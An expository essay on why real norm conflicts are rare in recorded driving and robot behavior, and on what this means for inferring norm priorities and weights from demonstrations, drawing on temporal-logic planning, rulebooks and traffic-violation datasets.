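# The scarcity of real norm conflicts in recorded behavior, and how to learn priorities despite it

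## Norms, conflicts and priorities

A norm is a requirement on behavior, such as keeping to your own side of the road, not interrupting people who are talking, or not injuring anyone. Robots and self-driving cars have to follow norms to work among people, and one way to give them norms is to have them learn from what people do. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, gives two reasons for this approach: there may be too many norms to program in advance, and they vary between cultures and over time. A machine also needs priorities, which determine which norm to keep when two conflict. Priorities are much harder to learn than the norms themselves, because people can usually keep all their norms at once and so recordings of their behavior contain few conflicts.

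A car comes up behind a delivery truck that is parked on a town street and fills the whole lane. A solid line runs down the center of the road, and a cyclist is riding toward the car on the other side. The driver can stop and wait, pull out at once and force the cyclist toward the curb, or let the cyclist go by and then cross the line. At least two norms of driving, usually called rules, apply here: do not hit anyone, and do not cross the solid line. A driver who crosses the line has committed a violation, however good the reason, and may also have shown a priority, namely that getting past the truck mattered more than keeping to the line. A recording of the drive by the car's sensors is a log, and a log given to a machine to learn from is a demonstration. A log from the day before, with no truck in the street, would fit either priority, because the driver kept to the line and also got where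 they were going.

### Norms as formulas

A planning program needs something more exact than an English sentence. Much of the research uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things unfold over time. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, work with a version that has four operators: G for "at every time from now on", F for "at some time", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Two norms for the street with the truck might look like this, where ¬ means "not":

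G ¬crossingLine

F pastTruck

A norm can require that something always hold, as in "always, the car is not crossing the line", or that something eventually happen, as in "eventually, the car is past the truck". A single lapse permanently breaks an "always" norm, while an "eventually" norm fails only if time runs out and, without a deadline, may never visibly fail. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, includes both kinds among its 19 driving rules. Staying on the correct side of the road is an "always" formula and reaching the goal is an "eventually" formula. Each covers a fixed stretch of time, so the car has a deadline for reaching the goal.

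A formula is either true or false of a given trajectory (the path a car takes, together with its timing), but when a car has to break some rule, its designers also want to know how badly. A violation score measures this and is zero if the trajectory complies. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy, defines a rule as simply such a scoring function. Its example is a speed limit of 45 km/h. A score of 1 for any excess is of little practical use, because once the car has gone over the limit, slowing down doesn't improve its score. Scoring the time spent above the limit favors slowing down, and multiplying that time by the size of the excess works better still. For lane keeping, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour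 and colleagues, 2021) suggests scoring the greatest distance the car strays over the lane divider, for example one meter.

The choice of score affects which trajectory is preferred. Chang and colleagues compared their rules with human judgments on pairs of trajectories from 92 traffic scenarios. When they tested whether just the car's center point, instead of its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, 69 of the benchmark's preferences changed and its agreement with people fell from about 81% to 79%.

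### Weights and rulebooks

One way to combine scores for separate rules into one decision is to give every norm a weight, which measures how bad it is to violate that norm, and add up the penalties. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not talk to people while they are speaking (5), do not get damaged (200), and do not let humans come to harm (40,000). The robot may suspend a norm for a time step if it takes a penalty equal to the norm's weight, and penalties shrink by 1% for each step into the future. In one trial, the robot meets a puddle that would damage it but that evaporates in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for neglected cleaning, while vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits.

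The other way is a rulebook, which Censi and colleagues introduced as a set of rules ordered by priority. If the ordering is complete, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie, so no number of small violations of lower rules can outweigh a difference on a higher one. The ordering may also be incomplete. In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and can either pass it closely within the lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more clearance. Their rulebook ranks "do not get stuck" above both lane keeping and clearance but doesn't rank those two against each other, so it does not determine which option is better. They consider this an advantage because engineers can then settle details that the rulebook's makers do not care about.

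Weights and orderings can rank trajectories differently in the same scene. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) scores several trajectories on three rules for a lane with a broken-down vehicle in it. The last column is the sum of the scores with equal weights.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
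| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass and stay out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Stay in the lane, no collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay in the lane and collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Halder and colleagues rank collision first, progress second and the lane third, and passing with a return to the lane comes out best. Suppose a stricter designer puts the lane above progress. Now staying behind wins, because it scores 0 on the lane where passing scores 1, and progress never enters into it. Equal weights still favor passing, by 2 to 5. (They also put staying safely behind level with a crash, which is a fair warning about equal weights.)

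The weighted sum gives the stricter designer's choice once the weight on lane violation is more than four times the weight on lost progress. In this example the scores are also capped, at 1 for collision, 6 for progress and 3 for the lane. Weights of 28 for collision, 7 for the lane and 1 for progress therefore reproduce the stricter ordering in every scene, since even the worst progress score, 6, cannot outweigh one unit of lane violation. Halder and colleagues point out that no set of weights will do this in general when scores vary continuously. This makes priorities hard to infer from behavior. A driver who stays behind the broken-down vehicle may hold a strict ordering, or may weight the lane at 5 or at 500, and the log would look the same.

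Both methods have faults. Weights that work in one scene often fail in another, and people easily misread them. A strict ordering can let a tiny difference on a higher rule outweigh a large difference on a lower one. Given scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2) on a higher and a lower rule, where lower scores are better, it prefers the first pair because of a difference of 0.001. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting scores into coarse steps before comparing them. The number of possible orders can also be very large. Chang and colleagues count more than 10^35 for their 19 rules, and rank seven groups of rules instead.

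### What counts as a norm conflict

Kasenberg defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the probability that an agent obeys all of its norms at once is zero. Write the norms as φ₁ to φₙ, and let a policy π be a complete plan for what to do in every circumstance. There is a conflict when

max over π of P(φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ) = 0.

Even the best plan, that is, has no chance of keeping everything. "Dilemma" means the same thing.

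Other definitions cover only pairs of norms. In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018), two norms conflict when fulfilling one violates the other. Unlike Kasenberg's definition, this one misses cases where three norms cannot all be satisfied although any two can. Xiao and colleagues describe a pedestrian who walks into a car's lane, where the car cannot avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed all at once. It may still be able to do any two of these, by braking within the lane, swerving at speed, or driving straight on and hitting the pedestrian.

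The definition even covers a case with only one norm. In the simplest of Kasenberg and Scheutz's trials, the robot's norm is that all rooms must always be clean, but it shares its two rooms with a human who keeps making messes. The probability of keeping that norm is zero, so the robot is in a norm conflict by the definition, although no question of priority arises because there is no second norm.

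A situation counts as a conflict only if the chance of keeping every rule is exactly zero. A car with one chance in a thousand of keeping every rule is not in conflict, though it faces nearly the same decision as a car with no chance. The definition also excludes choices about risk, such as how close to pass a cyclist who will probably not wobble, even though weights can handle these choices by multiplying the weight of each violation by its probability.

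### Situations that resemble a conflict

British law already covers the parked truck. Rule 165 of the Highway Code, on the government page *using the road 159 to 203*, forbids drivers to overtake across double white lines if the nearer line is solid, and refers them to rule 129. That rule, given in full in the bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road*, lets a driver cross the solid line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. If a cyclist is coming, the driver can wait a few seconds until the road is clear and then cross without breaking the rule. The norm is therefore closer to "always, if the car is crossing, then there is a stationary vehicle to pass and the road is clear", with a few more exceptions for side roads and slow horses. A machine that had instead learned "always, do not cross" would wrongly detect a violation when the driver crossed, and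 perhaps wrongly infer a priority between norms.

Written exceptions often follow general patterns. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists the usual ones: a more specific norm prevails over a more general one, a later norm over an earlier one, and a higher authority's norm over a lower authority's. The paper also shows that some supposed conflicts don't need to be resolved. For example, if you must cook on Monday and helping to cook is optional that morning, you can satisfy both norms by cooking on your own.

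A scene is a norm conflict only if no driver could keep every rule, so a dangerous scene need not be one. If the car in front brakes as hard as it can and the car behind has kept its distance, the second driver can brake too, and neither breaks a rule. Chang and colleagues built 27 near-accident scenes from collision reports filed in California. In the scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, one simple driving program broke at least one rule in 99.3% of simulated runs, compared with 76.6% of runs through ordinary traffic, also without pedestrians or cyclists. These figures count the program's failures and don't show how often a better driver could have kept every rule, so they don't measure how common conflicts are.

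People also break rules for convenience. Chang and colleagues open with two real incidents. In the first, a Waymo car swerves toward the oncoming lane because a scooter rider has fallen in front of it, and they report that it could not both stay in position and avoid the rider. In the second, a Tesla enters the oncoming lane to get around a large puddle, which they describe as a conflict between staying on the correct side of the road and keeping the passengers comfortable. The second case seems less like a real conflict, because even if comfort is a norm, the car might have satisfied both norms by slowing down and driving through the puddle.

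To find out whether a norm conflict forced a driver to break a rule, we can look for other trajectories the driver could have taken. Xiao and colleagues automate something similar with a program that fails a trajectory if it can find another that violates the rules less. In one test, a car had to get past a moving vehicle, a parked one and a pedestrian. The program found no trajectory that kept every rule, so the scene did contain a conflict. But a hand-drawn trajectory had a violation score of 0.682 on the minimum-speed rule, compared with 0.539 for the best trajectory the program found, so it broke the rule more than the conflict required.

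A questioner can also make two norms appear to conflict by leaving out an option. If someone is shown two drawings of the street, one in which the car squeezes the cyclist against the curb and one in which it runs into the truck, and is asked which is better, the answer gives some information about how that person compares the two violations. But the driver could have stopped. Censi and colleagues rule out stopping in their example of a car that must either hit an obstacle or cross a double line. They specify that the car is going too fast to stop, and without that condition there would be no dilemma.

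Two of Kasenberg and Scheutz's trials, in which broken glass lies on the floor, show how far a robot's choice depends on the available options. If the robot cannot warn the human, it vacuums up the glass and damages itself, for a penalty of 200, because leaving the glass for even one step would add a penalty of at least 5,001 for expected injury and neglected cleaning. If it can warn the human, it interrupts their phone call to do so and leaves the glass where it is, for a penalty of 103.96. The weights are the same in both trials, but an observer who saw only the first might conclude that the robot gives fairly little weight to avoiding damage to itself.

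### Is the blocked lane a conflict?

Suppose the only norms on the street are to hit nobody and not to cross the line. The car can follow both by stopping behind the truck for as long as the truck stays there, so the norms don't conflict, even if somebody would like to drive on. German law treats self-driving cars in much this way. According to the university magazine of TU Braunschweig (2023), section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act requires a car that could continue only by breaking traffic regulations to switch by itself to a state of minimal risk. A Bundestag committee text defines that state as one in which the car stops in the safest place it can find and turns on its hazard lights.

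If progress is also a norm, whether the norms conflict depends on the wording of the progress norm. "Eventually, the car is past the truck" has no deadline, so it creates no conflict as long as the truck may some day drive off. With a deadline, there is a conflict only if the truck is certain to stay until after the deadline. "Always, the car drives at least at the minimum speed" is far more demanding. It creates a conflict as soon as the car can keep up its speed only by crossing the line or hitting something.

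Xiao and colleagues ran almost this scene, with a parked vehicle, another car on the road and two pedestrians, one of whom had just got out of the parked vehicle. Their rules included a minimum speed, ranked below lane keeping. The program followed the ranking and stopped behind the parked vehicle, violating only the minimum speed. Xiao and colleagues remark that this "might not be a desirable behavior", relax the lane rule too, and obtain a trajectory that goes round the vehicle. By their own ranking, this trajectory is worse than stopping, so the priority they wrote down differs from the one they held. Priorities can also differ between vehicles. Chang and colleagues place progress near the bottom of their default ranking, but suggest raising it above the rules of the road for an ambulance on duty.

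Suppose a log shows a driver waiting for the cyclist and then crossing the line. The driver may treat progress as a norm that outranks the line, may be relying on an exception like the British one, or may just be impatient. Telling these explanations apart requires other scenes. Behind a slow tractor, which the British exception does not cover, a driver relying on the exception would stay back, while the other two might both pull out.

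## Inferring norm weights from watched behavior

A slow tractor would help to tell the driver's possible motives apart, but a machine that learns from logs has only the scenes people happened to drive through. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, of Tufts University, first wrote a planner that computes behavior from norms and their weights, and then a method that infers the weights from behavior. The method uses the planner to test a guess at someone's weights by working out how a person with those weights would have behaved.

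### From weights to behavior

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner first converts each norm's formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states that moves between them according to what is true at each step. The automaton for "always, the car is not crossing the line" needs only two states, "kept so far" and "broken", and it can't return from the second to the first. Other norms need more memory. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a caregiving robot that should help a patient from when the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent. What the robot should do depends on a signal it may have received long ago, so the automaton's state records which signal came last.

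At every time step the planner picks an ordinary action, such as vacuuming, and also picks, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton, as though the step had never happened, and costs the norm's weight. The violation cost of a trajectory τ for a norm φ is therefore the discounted number of steps that one would have to leave out for the rest to satisfy the norm:

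Viol(τ, φ) = min over J of Σ γ^t, summed over the steps t in J

J is any set of steps whose removal leaves a trajectory that keeps the norm, and γ is the discount, 0.99 in the trials. If a car is over the line during steps 4 and 5, the cheapest repair is to leave out those two steps, and the cost is 0.99^4 + 0.99^5, or about 1.91. A weight of 7 on the line would turn that into a penalty of 13.4. The cost depends on how long the car is over the line and not on how far, so a car with one wheel over the paint pays the same as a car entirely in the oncoming lane. (A designer could fix this by adding a second norm for the second case.)

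The planner then looks for the behavior with the lowest expected total, w₁Viol(τ, φ₁) + … + wₙViol(τ, φₙ). It merges the state of the world and the states of all the automata into one large state, and computes the lowest expected total achievable from each large state by repeatedly updating its estimate from the estimates for the states that could come next. Since the world is partly random, the robot also goes back over its history after each step and recomputes which suspensions would have given the lowest total, based on what actually happened.

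Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the time and space their method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of kept and suspended norms for every ordinary action, and the 19 driving rules of the ScenicRules benchmark would give 524,288. They also assume that the robot knows the probability of every outcome of every action, which is realistic for a simulated vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car.

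### What the vacuum cleaner did

The robot shares two rooms with a human, who has a one in eight chance of moving between them at each step. In three of the four trials, the human also makes a new mess one step in five. Vacuuming drains the robot's battery, which it can recharge at a dock. Damage to the robot is permanent.

In the first trial the robot has only its cleaning norm, which it can't fully keep. It vacuums for as long as it can, docks to recharge and starts again. It incurs a penalty for dirt that accumulates while it is docked, but if its battery died it could never clean again. With a weight of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the total penalty for a violation that lasts forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

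In the second trial, the one with the puddle, waiting has a cost of 2.97 and vacuuming has a cost of 200. If the human makes a mess in the other room, the robot cleans it up while the puddle dries. Kasenberg and Scheutz didn't program the robot to do this; it does so because that course of action has the lowest cost.

In the other two trials, broken glass lies on the floor. In the trial where the robot can't warn the human, leaving the glass for even one step would carry a penalty of 5,001. Most of that comes from the risk of injury, a one-in-eight chance that the human walks in multiplied by a weight of 40,000. In the trial where the robot can warn the human, it gives the warning and leaves the glass, for a penalty of 103.96. Interrupting the phone call accounts for 3.96 of that (a weight of 5, discounted by one step, times a 0.8 probability that the human is still on the phone), and the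 other 100 is for the floor staying dirty forever.

That 100 depends on the discount. If penalties shrank by 0.2% per step instead of 1%, a permanently dirty floor would carry a total penalty of 500, and the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass and damage itself, for a penalty of 200, even though the importance of the norms had not changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less. The discount is one more unknown for an observer inferring the weights, and a wrong guess about it will produce a wrong weight.

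The robot's behavior looks sensible in all four trials, but Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights, so the trials test the planner and not whether anyone actually holds those weights. The trials also show that behavior determines weights only loosely, even when there are plenty of conflicts. With the other three weights fixed, the robot waits for the puddle to dry if the weight on damage is above 2.97, and it warns the human and leaves the glass if the weight is above 103.96. Where it can't give a warning, it vacuums up the glass if the weight is below 5,001. Every weight from 104 to 5,000 therefore produces the same behavior in all four trials, and an observer could not tell the actual weight of 200 from a weight of 4,000.

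This is a general difficulty with inferring motives from behavior. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) describes the mapping from such parameters to behavior as "nonsmooth and highly redundant". It is redundant because many settings give the same behavior (multiplying all four of the robot's weights by ten, for example, does not change its behavior). It is nonsmooth because behavior stays the same over a wide range of weights and then changes all at once, as here when the weight on damage falls below 103.96.

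### From behavior back to weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), present an algorithm for the reverse problem. It takes recorded behavior and a list of norms, already written as formulas, and computes a weight for each norm. As Kasenberg explains, the algorithm searches for the weights whose optimal behavior is closest to the observed behavior, and measures closeness by relative entropy. If p(a) is how often the person takes action a in some state, and q(a) is how often someone with the guessed weights would take it, the relative entropy is

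Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), summed over the actions a.

The score is zero when the predicted and observed behavior match, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose a driver who comes up behind a parked truck waits 80% of the time and crosses the line the other 20%. A set of weights that predicts an even split scores 0.193, while a set that predicts 75% and 25% scores 0.007 and is a much better explanation. If the weights predict that the driver will never cross, a single crossing makes the score infinite, so any practical version has to allow for some mistakes.

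The algorithm lowers the score by combining gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps toward a lower score, with fixed-point iteration, which feeds a calculation its own output until the answer stops changing. It makes the comparison in the planner's large states, which include the automata. A log doesn't contain these states. It may record that a car crossed the line, but not which norm the driver regarded as suspended or for how long, so the program has to reconstruct that.

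Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, look back on this work and on a related method that searches for the norms as well as the weights. They say that the methods had formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains. A town street with other traffic is not a small domain.

A more common approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward for each state of the world rather than norms. Kasenberg and colleagues tested a standard version on the caregiving robot. In each of 500 trials, the program received 30 correct demonstrations, each 30 steps long, and then performed the task itself. In every trial, it gave unwanted care or withheld wanted care on 30% to 70% of steps, about what one would expect from tossing a coin. The reward depended only on the current state, which didn't include the patient's last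 signal.

One fix is to add the last signal to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer who knows which parts of the past to add already practically knows the norm. That seems right for a robot meant to learn unfamiliar norms, but it is less of a problem for driving, where most of the rules are written down. The failure is also one of memory, and better memory helps a learner represent a norm but not rank two norms that it has never seen conflict.

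### A thousand episodes without a conflict

Two norms might apply to a driver, "always, the car is not crossing the line" and "eventually, the car is past this point", with a deadline for the second. If we record 1,000 drives along the street on days with no truck, the driver can keep both norms for certain on each drive, and does.

Let the weights be w₁ and w₂, both greater than zero. A drive that keeps both norms has a violation cost of zero, and any other drive costs more than that. The best behavior is therefore to keep both, whether the weights are 1 and 1, 1 and 500, or 500 and 1. There may be many ways to do so, faster or slower, but if the driver picks among them for reasons unrelated to the weights, the probability of the whole record D is the same number, c, for every pair of weights. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives

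P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / Σ P(D | w′) P(w′) = c P(w) / c = P(w).

The sum runs over all candidate pairs of weights w′, whose prior probabilities add up to 1. After 1,000 drives, or even a million, an observer should believe exactly what they believed about the weights before the first.

When every pair of weights scores equally well, an algorithm that returns a best estimate can hide this. Gradient descent has no slope to follow, so it stops where it began. Someone who started both weights at 1 would get back 1 and 1, and might report that drivers consider keeping to the line exactly as important as getting past.

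The same record would work very well for finding the norms themselves. The Tufts group's method for finding norms, as Kasenberg and colleagues describe it, favors short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than a robot acting at random would. A random driver would often cross the line, so 1,000 drives without a crossing are strong evidence for a norm against it. A learner can therefore be confident about every norm on its list and still have no idea how to rank them.

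Now let the truck come back and stay until after the deadline, so that the driver must either cross the line or be late. Assume that the driver acts on their own priority four times out of five and does the opposite otherwise, through haste or inattention. An observer who starts out undecided should update like this:

| Drive | What the driver does | Probability that the line comes first |
|---|---|---|
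| 1 to 1,000 | Keeps both norms | 50% |
| 1,001 | Waits behind the truck | 80% |
| 1,002 | Waits | 94% |
| 1,003 | Crosses the line | 80% |
| 1,004 | Waits | 94% |
| 1,005 | Waits | 98% |

Only the five conflicts change the odds that the driver puts the line before the deadline. Each wait is four times as likely from a driver who puts the line first as from one who puts the deadline first, so it multiplies those odds by four, and the crossing divides them by four.

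Even then, the observer has learned only which norm comes first. Estimating the ratio of their weights takes conflicts of different sizes. Suppose the norm "always, the car is moving" replaces the deadline, going around the truck takes three steps, and there is no discount. A driver who waits through a 10-step stop but crosses the line to avoid a 60-step stop must give each step over the line between 3.3 and 20 times the weight of a step at a standstill. Seeing the driver's choice at a 30-step stop would narrow that range. If the driver had also waited through the 60-step stop, the ratio would have a lower limit of 20 and no upper limit.

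The argument about the 1,000 drives assumed a driver who makes no mistakes when both norms can be kept. Many models of human error assume instead that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so under such a model even slips on an empty street are informative. But slips depend on how hard a norm is to keep as well as how much the driver cares about it. If a driver drifts over the line on 12 drives and misses the deadline on 2, the model would imply that the deadline matters more to them, even though the lane may just be narrow and the deadline generous. Separating the two effects requires knowing how hard each norm is to keep on that street.

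Scheutz and Little have since tried a learner that doesn't use weights. It treats an action as obligatory if every demonstrator takes it in a given state, as permitted if demonstrators differ, and as forbidden if nobody has taken it. In a simulated supermarket, it learned to shop without violating any norms. They point out that it may treat an action as obligatory when it is merely the best one, or as forbidden when it is merely a poor one. Conflicts are harder still for it because, taken literally, the scheme forbids every action, even standing still, in a state that no demonstrator has ever been in.

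### How much recording ten norms would need

Ten norms form 45 pairs, and a learner that relies on recordings has to wait for the norms in each pair to conflict. How long this takes depends on how often conflicts occur. The rate assumed here is one conflict per 100 hours of driving. Each conflict is assumed to involve exactly two norms, with all 45 pairs equally likely.

Seeing every pair at least once then takes an average of 45 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/45), or about 198 conflicts. New pairs turn up quickly at first, but once 44 have appeared, the last one takes another 45 conflicts on average. At the assumed rate, 198 conflicts take about 19,800 hours of driving, which is 54 years for one person driving an hour a day, or 25 days for a fleet of 100 cars each driven eight hours a day.

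The fleet's figure looks manageable largely because it assumes that all pairs of norms are equally likely to conflict. Getting past an obstacle and keeping to the line must conflict far more often than yielding to an ambulance and not driving onto an occupied sidewalk. If the rarest pair accounts for one conflict in 10,000, its first appearance takes a million hours on average, or more than three years for the fleet. One appearance would only bring the observer in the table to 80%. Five would take 17 years, and the fleet would have to pool its drivers' data as though they all had the same priorities.

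If people rank their norms in a single strict order, a learner that knows that A outranks B and B outranks C can infer that A outranks C without seeing them conflict. It still has to see a conflict between each of the nine pairs of neighbors in the order, since nothing else can settle those. If all pairs are equally likely to conflict, this takes about 127 conflicts instead of 198. General principles can settle other pairs without any observation. The system in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) resolves conflicts using the time at which each norm was given and whether the behavior that one norm covers falls within what another covers. These principles can't rank two norms that were given together and cover different things, such as keeping to the line and making progress. If people use weights instead of a strict order, the total goes up again, because the learner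 needs to see several conflicts of different sizes for each pair.

The assumed rate could also be far too low. Kasenberg and Scheutz write that norm conflicts are "more the 'norm' than the exception in everyday life". If that meant one conflict per hour of driving, 198 conflicts would take only 198 hours. The frequency of conflicts depends heavily on how demanding the norms are. The vacuum cleaner is in conflict all day because its norm requires every room to be clean at every moment, and a driver with a norm of never being delayed would be in conflict at every red light. Such conflicts are plentiful, but they would mostly involve the same few pairs of norms, and the rarest pair could remain as rare as before.

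### Small risks in ordinary driving

A good objection to all this is that ordinary driving is full of information about priorities. The 1,000 drives were uninformative because the driver could be certain of keeping both norms, and real drivers almost never can. Anyone who drives accepts some chance of hitting somebody, and constantly raises or lowers it by choosing how fast to go and how much room to leave. In making these choices, drivers weigh one norm against another, even though no conflict is present by Kasenberg's definition. The planner would handle these choices just as it handled the broken glass.

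A driver's choice of speed could reveal how much weight they give a collision relative to delay. Suppose, using invented risks, that driving a one-kilometer street at 40 km/h instead of 50 lowers the chance of hitting someone from three in ten million to one in ten million. The slower trip takes 18 seconds longer. A driver who stays at 50 accepts an extra risk of two in ten million to save 18 seconds, and so must give a collision less weight than 18/0.0000002 = 90 million seconds of delay, or almost three years. A driver who slows down must give it more. A year of logs would contain thousands of such choices, at different speeds and with different risks, and together they could confine the weight to a fairly narrow range even if none of them involved a dilemma.

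This shows that we can sometimes learn about weights from records without conflicts. It also rules out the strictest kind of priority, because a driver who put avoiding collisions above everything else, and counted even the smallest difference in risk, would drive at a crawl or stay at home.

However, these choices only reveal priorities among the norms they involve. A driver's choice of speed and distance trades the risk of a collision against time. It doesn't show whether the driver would rather cross a solid line or mount an empty sidewalk, or whether a household robot should interrupt a phone call to report a small leak. For norms that people can keep without effort or risk, the 1,000 drives are still a fair description.

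The calculation also depends on how large the driver believes the risks are. If the driver at 50 km/h thinks the extra risk is a tenth of its real size, the same choice shows only that a collision weighs less than 900 million seconds. Behavior depends on the weight multiplied by the believed probability, and a log contains neither. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this problem in their simulation by assuming that the robot knows all the probabilities, but an observer can't make that assumption so easily about human drivers.

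Everyday risks also cannot show whether a norm is absolute, meaning that a person would not knowingly break it for any gain. Suppose one driver gives a collision a weight of 50 million seconds, whatever its probability. A second driver makes the same trade-offs for any risk below one in a hundred, but refuses any higher risk, however much time it would save. The first driver would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting someone only if it saved at least 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days. No ordinary trip offers a saving like that, so the two drivers leave identical logs. A planner fitted to those logs could end up with either driver's priorities, and the difference would matter only when a collision was likely and a great deal depended on not stopping.

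## Rule violations in ordinary traffic recordings

Unlike the driver in the 1,000 invented drives, who kept every norm, real drivers break the rules of the road often enough that a recording of busy traffic shows violations within minutes. Most of these violations give a learner little evidence about priorities, because the driver was not breaking one norm to keep a more important one.

### Two checks of drivers against the rules

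Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated some of Germany's rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic and tested them on recorded drivers. They split each rule into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do), and moved the exceptions into the premise:

G (premise → conclusion)

The arrow means "implies". For the ban on passing on the right, the premise excludes dense traffic and acceleration lanes, among other situations. Where the law was vague, the definitions came from court rulings. For example, an overtaking car must be "substantially" faster than the other, which was taken to mean 10 km/h faster, based on a ruling about trucks.

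They ran six such formulas on recordings of a merge in Germany and a highway merge in China, both from the public INTERACTION dataset. A program turns each formula into an automaton, replays the recording and flags every car that breaks the rule. The safe-distance rule requires drivers to leave enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly, assuming they take one second to react. Drivers were too close about 8% of the time in the German scene and about 4% in the Chinese one. In both, roughly one lane change in four left too small a gap to the car behind.

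The formulas also covered the zipper merge rule, under which cars from a lane that is ending take turns with cars in the lane beside it. About 1% of cars in the German scene and more than 2% in the Chinese one broke this rule. Esterle and colleagues point out that it contradicts another rule, which gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, and that the law sets no priority between them. Even so, both drivers can usually comply if the driver in the through lane makes room and the merging driver waits for that room.

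Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured how far drivers depart from the speed limit and from the three-second rule for following distance, a recommended practice in the United States. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each from six American cities. To score distance, the program draws a line from the front of each car to where the car will be in three seconds at its current speed. If the line hits another car, the score is the distance to that car divided by the length of the line. Otherwise it is 1. A car that would cover 9 meters and has 8.5 meters free scores 0.94. The speed score is the limit divided by the car's speed, with a maximum of 1, so a car doing 60 where the limit is 50 scores 0.83.

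Just over half of the drivers kept the three-second distance throughout, and the mean score was 0.867. For the speed limit, more than 60% of the scores were a perfect 1 and the mean was 0.967. Few scores fell below 0.75, which corresponds to driving a third over the limit. Bogdoll and colleagues excluded cars below 80% of the limit from the speed measurement to filter out parked cars and traffic jams, so the result mostly describes drivers who were free to speed.

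The two studies' distance results can't be compared, because their rules differ so much. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 meters per second, so the three-second rule requires a gap of about 42 meters. If both cars are going that fast and can brake equally hard, the German formula requires only the 14 meters that the second car covers before its driver reacts. A driver 25 meters behind would comply with the German formula but score 0.6 on the three-second rule.

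### Larger counts

Recent counts on other recordings also show many violations. *SinD 2.0* (2026) covers about 53,000 road users in 22.8 hours of drone recordings from six intersections in four Chinese cities. Its automatic labels include 19,550 violations by vehicles, or about five per kilometer driven. The rate of crossing a solid line just before the stop line was 21% at the Tianjin site and 53% at one Chongqing site. Red-light running reached 18% at another Chongqing site.

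Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, examined 103,288 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving software based on recorded human driving. The human driver failed at least one automatic check in 12,576 scenes (12.2%), even though the benchmark's makers had tried to screen out scenes in which the driver scored badly on an earlier set of checks. Drivers failed the lane-keeping check in 9,982 scenes, the traffic-light check in 2,156, the driving-direction check in 876 and the collision check in only 10.

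Calling norm conflicts rare can seem odd when violations are this common, and the traffic literature can add to the confusion by using "conflict" for a near-collision. *FLUID* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.8 conflicts per minute at three Chinese intersections, involving about 15% of motor vehicles. These are pairs of vehicles that would collide within two seconds if neither changed course.

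### What a tailgater gives up

Violations are much more common than conflicts because people often break rules they could have kept. A driver who tailgates on an open highway can drop back at any time without breaking another rule. The driver is tailgating out of haste or habit, not to keep some other norm. Since Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner keeps every norm when it can, a learner built on it has to treat tailgating as a mistake, a sign that the driver gives no weight to keeping a safe distance, or the result of a goal missing from the list of norms.

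A designer could add the missing goal, making progress, as a norm. Tailgating would then count as a conflict between keeping a safe distance and making progress, but it would not show how drivers rank any other pair of norms.

Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that measurements like theirs reveal the "true importance" of a rule, which may differ from what developers assume. Such measurements are useful because a self-driving car designed to assume that everyone obeys the rules can disturb traffic. But how often people break a rule also depends on how tempting it is to break and how likely they are to be punished. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that drivers may keep to the speed limit better than to the safe distance because the penalties for speeding are higher. If so, the difference between 0.967 and 0.867 partly reflects enforcement.

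### Three readings of one violation

Suppose a recording from a merging road shows a car at 50 km/h, 8 meters behind the car ahead, where the German formula requires 14. This could be a real conflict if another car pushed in five seconds ago and a truck right behind leaves the driver no room to brake. But if the driver has been following this closely for half a minute with an empty road behind, the violation may just be convenient.

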